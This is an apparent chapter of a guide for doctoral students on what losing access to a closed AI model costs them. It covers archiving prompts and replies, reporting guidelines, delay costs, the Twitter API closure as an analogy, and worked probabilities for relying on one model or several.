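Archiving a single model costs a doctoral student little, and may cost nothing if she uses a university disk. For training histories, she should keep only the checkpoints she used. *Learning to Read Out* uses only 32 per model, most of them from the first 10,000 steps.

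### Archiving experiments on a closed model

With a closed model, the student can save only what she sent and what she received. She should record the snapshot name, the time of each request, every setting (including those she left at the default), the API and library versions, the full prompt and the unedited reply. She should also keep refusals, errors and empty replies, since a later reader may want to count them differently. For an agent, she also needs the output of every tool and the starting state of the simulated network. The 25,000 conversations in the sycophancy study would take up only about 130 megabytes of text.

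The student can use these files to score the replies again, have a second person label a sample, or test an idea that came to her later, such as whether GPT-5 apologised before it gave in. She can also send the saved prompts to a new model and compare its replies with the old ones, as long as the settings match.

A bug in the prompts is much worse than one in the scoring, because the model answered the wrong question and she can't ask the right one. Nor can she add a control, try another temperature, recover probabilities she didn't save or look at activations. Rare behaviours are a further difficulty. If a model shows a behaviour with probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of roughly

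p ≈ 3 / n.

If none of a student's 5,000 saved replies contains sabotage, she can say the rate is probably below 0.06 per cent under the conditions she tested. After the model is shut down, she can't collect more replies to lower that limit.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Software engineering researchers have done most of the work on reporting standards for experiments like these. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers for signs that the research would be hard to repeat. They sorted the problems into seven groups: code, data, documentation, software environment, versions, the model itself, and legal or access restrictions. A student could use these groups as a checklist for her archive.

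Some conferences award badges to papers that share their materials. Siddiq and colleagues found that a badge often shows that the files exist but doesn't guarantee that they run or will keep running. They propose grading papers in stages on several aspects of reproducibility instead of awarding a single pass. A student can test her archive by having a colleague run it on a clean machine, because she won't notice if it depends on a file that exists only on her laptop.

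*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) contains eight guidelines, which 22 researchers wrote together and revised in June 2026. The researchers ask authors to report model versions and settings, describe the prompts and surrounding system, publish interaction logs, and check the model's outputs against human judgement. They also ask for an open model as a baseline. Some of these practices are mandatory and others only recommended, depending on the type of study. The guidelines don't bind safety conferences, but little in them is specific to software.

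Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, argues for using only open models wherever possible, including for scoring other models' answers. This is sound advice for scoring, but it can't help a student whose question is about GPT-5, because no result from Olmo, an open model, would answer it.

For a student who studies a closed model, running the same test on an open one as a baseline is a cheap compromise. Suppose she also runs her sycophancy test on a stored copy of Qwen3 8B, which gives in to famous experts 30 per cent of the time and to laymen 18 per cent. The 25,000 conversations would take a little over an hour on one graphics card and cost about $4. In 2030 another student reruns the archived test on Qwen3 and gets the same figures, within the margin of error, so the questions and scoring evidently still work. If a new closed model then defers to experts less than GPT-5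 did, she can reasonably attribute the change to the model or its service. If Qwen3's figures have also changed, she should first look for a fault in the software.

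## What the loss of a model costs a doctoral student

A student who loses a model mostly loses time. Repeating the sycophancy study on GPT-6.2 Sol costs about $225 in API fees. But if she spends six weeks checking the scoring, rerunning the conditions and rewriting the chapter, on a stipend of $3,000 a month, her time costs about $4,100. The delay can set her back by more than six weeks if it makes her miss a conference, funding or job deadline.

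### How three weeks become four months

Suppose a student plans to submit a paper to NeurIPS by 6 May 2026 but needs three more weeks to move her experiments to a new model. Her next chance would be ICLR, where she would get a decision in late January 2027 instead of on 24 September 2026.

She can work on another chapter in the meantime, so she hasn't lost four months of work. But faculty applications at American universities are often due in November or December. If NeurIPS had accepted the paper, she could have listed it as a publication. Now she has to list it as under review, which gives a hiring committee much less information.

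A delay also costs a student more when it outlasts her funding. If her money runs out in August and she would have finished in June, a six-month delay leaves her four months to pay for herself. She might teach, borrow, or start a job and write in the evenings, which usually takes longer.

When a doctoral student loses access to a model, the quickest solution is often to narrow the thesis. She can drop the affected chapter, or keep it without the control experiment she can no longer run and claim less. Her committee may well accept this, but it works badly if the chapter was supposed to link the others, for example by comparing an old model with a new one.

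A doctoral student may need the model even after her defence, since examiners can ask for changes. In Jiang's *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the supervisor certifies that Jiang made any revisions the committee required. The student should still have a working model on the day of her defence in case a revision needs new data.

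### Doctoral students after ChatGPT

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, about the years when large language models took over their field. The researchers describe students whose topics stopped being interesting because a new model could do the task, not students who had lost access to a model.

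Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried an early version of GPT-3 on his recent students' dissertation topics. He felt he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the same university, recalls that after ChatGPT, students who had already started their dissertations "had to pivot hard". Some students formed support groups. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas thought about dropping out but stayed. Dugan knew nobody who quit, though some put off their work or became cynical.

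So the students affected seem usually to have changed direction and had an unhappy year rather than abandoned their degrees. The evidence is weak, because Dugan could speak only for people he knew, and most of the people quoted have done well since.

Ignat, Jin and colleagues (2023), a University of Michigan research group and its students, wrote *Has It All Been Solved?* to help students who no longer knew what to study. They collected and grouped ideas, which small teams of students developed into 45 research directions. Each direction had to be rich enough for a thesis, be affordable for a university lab and not depend directly on a paid resource such as a commercial API. Li, Han and colleagues (2023) similarly proposed more than 20 dissertation topics in *Defining a New NLP Playground*, because they thought the new models had put doctoral students in particular at a disadvantage.

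Avoiding a paid API doesn't make a topic safe. Ignat and colleagues included complex reasoning partly because language models often made obvious mistakes with numbers. By the end of 2025, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B answered nearly every question correctly on one mathematics benchmark. A student who started a thesis about those mistakes in 2023 would probably have had to change its focus before she finished.

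### When Twitter closed its research API

Social media researchers have counted the projects they lost when a company withdrew access. This is only an analogy, since they lost a data source rather than a language model.

Twitter had let academics collect about 10 million posts a month for free. In February 2023 it gave a week's notice that this would end, then repeatedly delayed the change, for about three months in all. The new basic plan cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts, a thousandth as many. Plans for large studies started at $42,000 a month.

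In September 2023, seven months after the announcement, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to such data, surveyed 167 researchers. Dang reported for Reuters that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled, 27 had moved to another platform and 47 were continuing. Of these 151 projects, 104, or 69 per cent, had stopped or moved. Only about a quarter of those 104 had found another platform, and nearly half were stalled.

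These shares are probably too high for social media research as a whole. The coalition sent the survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, and people who had lost a project had more reason to answer. Fear of legal action also caused some of the harm. Most respondents said they had cancelled or paused work because of the API changes, but 104 of the 167 also worried about legal action after Twitter, by then called X, sued a group that had criticised it.

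Kai-Cheng Yang had just finished his doctorate at Indiana University when he told The Verge, "My whole PhD, my whole career, is pretty much based on Twitter data" (*Twitter just closed the book on academic research*, 2023). Mamo started using Twitter for an undergraduate project in 2016, kept using it through a doctorate, and had to look for other sources after the closure. Akin Unver, a computational social scientist in Turkey, told Research Professional News that the changes had "messed up entire master's theses, PhD dissertations, research programmes", though he didn't say how many.

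Yang also lost much of the value of Botometer, a tool he had helped to build. It needed Twitter's data to estimate whether an account was a bot. Josephine Lukito, who helped to run the survey, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Botometer was "effectively defunct" by December 2023 (*Q&A*, 2023). In an open letter reprinted in Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023), the coalition estimated that the new prices would end at least 76 long-term efforts, including dashboards, tools and code packages.

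A tool that other people use is good evidence of a student's skill when she applies for jobs. If she publishes a safety test that works only with one company's API, an employer who tries it two years later may just get an error. She can avoid this by writing the test so that users can plug in any model.

Losing an ordinary closed model probably sets a doctoral student back less than losing access to Twitter data did. A student of sycophancy can put the same questions to another company's model, often at a similar price, whereas a student who studied what people wrote on Twitter couldn't substitute data from Reddit. The loss is more like losing Twitter if she has fine-tuned GPT-4.1, because she can't move her fine-tuned copies anywhere else.

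The move away from Twitter also had a benefit. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API and Its Chilling and Dispersal* (Bruns, 2024), a set of notes from a conference talk about the survey, calls the resulting spread of research across platforms "not entirely unwelcome". Researchers had studied Twitter more than its share of ordinary users justified. Safety researchers may likewise study one convenient model too much.

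Neither the survey figures nor Quanta's interviews show how many doctoral students graduated late or got worse jobs, so a student can't use them to estimate how likely losing a model is to keep her from getting a degree or a job.

### One model or three

Without such data, a made-up example can at least show what a student gains by spreading her chapters across several models. Suppose her thesis has three chapters, each model has a 30 per cent chance of becoming unusable before she finishes, and redoing a chapter takes six months.

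If all three chapters use the same model, she has a 30 per cent chance of losing 18 months. If each uses a different model and the losses are independent, she faces three separate 30 per cent chances of losing six months. The expected delay is the same:

0.3 × 18 = 3 × 0.3 × 6 = 5.4 months.

But the delay is spread very differently.

| Delay | Same model for all three chapters | Different model for each chapter |
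|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 34.3% |
| 6 months | 0% | 44.1% |
| 12 months | 0% | 18.9% |
| 18 months | 30% | 2.7% |

Using three models instead of one lowers the chance of having to redo the whole thesis from 30 to 2.7 per cent, but raises the chance of having to redo at least one chapter from 30 to 65.7 per cent.

Whether one model or three is the better plan depends on how late the student can finish. If her funding ends the month she plans to finish, any delay is a serious problem, so one model is the safer choice. If she has six months to spare, the chance of overrunning is 30 per cent with one model and 21.6 per cent with three. With a year to spare, the chance is still 30 per cent with one model but falls to 2.7 per cent with three.

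The 30 per cent figure is not an estimate. A student who starts a year-long chapter at a random point in GPT-5's service life has a 75 per cent chance of losing the model before finishing. With a stored copy of Qwen3, the chance is close to zero.

### The value of a second model

A student can also run each chapter on two models, either of which is enough to support it. If the losses are independent, her chance of losing both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, and the expected delay for the whole thesis falls from 5.4 months to 1.6.

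It is risky to assume that models will retire independently, especially if they come from the same company. OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 and o3 on the same day, so a student who used one as a backup for the other would still have a 30 per cent risk of losing both. Spreading three chapters across three models doesn't make the thesis any safer if those models retire together.

Models from different companies can also become unusable at the same time. Reviewers might decide that they are all too old, or a university might ban its researchers from sending data to any commercial API.

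Let p be the chance of losing the first model, D the months needed to redo the chapter, and q the chance that the second model is gone too if the first one is. A backup then saves an expected

p × D × (1 − q)

months per chapter. With p = 0.3 and D = 6, this gives:

| Backup model | q | Expected saving per chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Retires on the same day as the first | 100% | None |
| Closed, from another company, independent | 30% | 1.3 months |
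| Open weights, stored on the student's disk | 2% (assumed) | 1.8 months |

On average, the backup is worth having if it adds less than that to the work on the chapter. For a text-only study such as the one on sycophancy, it adds far less, about a week's work and a few dollars. The case is less clear for the break-in study, because a full second run would cost around $2,000. Tracing a circuit by hand in a second model could take longer than the backup would save, and a student doing this work normally has the first model on her own disk.

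A student with little to spare might spend more to avoid a six-month delay than doing so saves on average, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected losses.

A second model helps only if it can replace the first, which it can't do in a chapter about GPT-5 itself. If the chapter is about whether a certain instruction reduces sycophancy, either model might do, provided the student saw the effect in both. She also has to run every new condition on both models. If she last used the backup for the pilot, losing the first model would leave her with most of the chapter to redo.

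### How researchers explain their choice of model

A student will have to defend her choice of models to her examiners, and a few lines in the thesis can answer the obvious questions. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), a master's thesis, develops a method for detecting false or unsupported statements using a model's internal layers. One of its five research questions is how well the method carries over to other benchmarks and other models. This is a sensible way to set up a thesis, because finding that the method doesn't work on another model would still answer the question, whereas the same result would have been a failure if the author had promised a detector for all language models.

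A rule for choosing models is easier to defend than a list of reasons for each one. The 2026 paper *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* studies seven models and explains the choice in a few sentences. The models had to have open weights because the study concerns internal representations. From each of several prominent families, the researchers took the most recent release on Hugging Face when they ran the experiments, in the largest version that fit on their one graphics card. They compared layers by relative depth, such as a quarter or half of the way through the model, so that the same plan worked for models with different numbers of layers.

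Because the rule refers to the date of the experiments, a student can cite it when a reviewer asks why a later release is missing. The rule also makes clear that hardware limited the choice, and examiners can hardly blame a student for that.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only Pythia-70m and gives these reasons for the choice. EleutherAI created Pythia as an open resource for researchers outside companies and designed parts of it to make interpretability research easier. Pythia also has the same basic architecture as leading commercial models. These are good reasons to study Pythia-70m, but the shared architecture doesn't show that a much larger model handles singular and plural in the same way.

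### The case for staying with one model

A student who stays with one model works faster because she already has the code, prompts and baseline results, and she knows which odd replies come from the model and which come from a bug. The expected delay was 5.4 months under both plans, so if working faster saves her two months on the second chapter and two on the third, she finishes four months earlier on average than she would under the other plan.

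Redoing three chapters that rely on the same model may also take less than 18 months, because much of the work on the first chapter can be reused for the others. If the chapters take six, four and four months, the expected delay drops to 4.2 months, and the four months she saves almost offset it. She still has a 30 per cent chance of finishing ten months behind schedule, so this suits a student whose supervisor can find money for another year.

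Detailed knowledge of one model can also be useful to other people. The paper on grammatical number explains how Pythia works in far more depth than such papers normally do, to make its analysis precise. A student who had divided her time among six models would find it hard to explain any of them in that depth.

Old models also still appear in new research. In October 2026, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* used GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models. The seven models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* include GPT-2 XL and Pythia-12b. The circuit in GPT-2 Small was influential enough that other researchers looked for its parts in Pythia years later. A student who knows GPT-2 well can still find colleagues who will read her work, though these examples don't prove that reviewers like old models.

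Methods last longer than models. A student who has learned to design a control condition, train a probe or check whether a direction in a model's activations really causes a behaviour can do the same on any model whose internals she can access. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra and Cho, 2023) makes a similar point about research questions. In 2005, large models built from counts of short word sequences began to change machine translation. The paper identifies problems from that time that researchers still hadn't solved in 2023, such as how to evaluate a system realistically.

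Some of the people Quanta interviewed had followed a single model early in their careers. Anna Rogers was a young postdoc when everyone in her group felt they had to work on BERT, the Google model that dominated the field from late 2018. By the time of the interview, she was an associate professor in Copenhagen and the editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review. Julian Michael was a doctoral student when BERT's release led people to drop many projects, and he went on to run an AI safety group at Scale AI. The upheaval evidently didn't ruin either career. But Quanta had little reason to interview people whose careers it did ruin, so these examples don't show how often that happens.

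Employers can change what they want faster than students can retrain. Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face when ChatGPT came out. Within weeks, her manager told her that the company had dismissed part of the research team and that everyone else would either build base models or turn them into assistants. Until then, she says, people had mostly chosen their own research. What she learned from the new work later helped her raise money for her own company.

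A student can't prepare for the loss of a model by guessing which one will matter in five years. If an AI company hires her to study a model it hasn't released, she can't have used it before, so the company has to judge her by skills that carry over. A university presumably cares more about whether she has a research question that will keep her busy for the next ten years. In either interview, a student who spent her doctorate on Llama 3 should be able to explain what she would do on the first day with a different model.

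When Julie Kallini started her doctorate at Stanford in 2023, nobody knew which topics would survive, so she made sure she knew the fundamentals of machine learning well. She told Quanta it wasn't wise to specialise only in "potentially fleeting trends".
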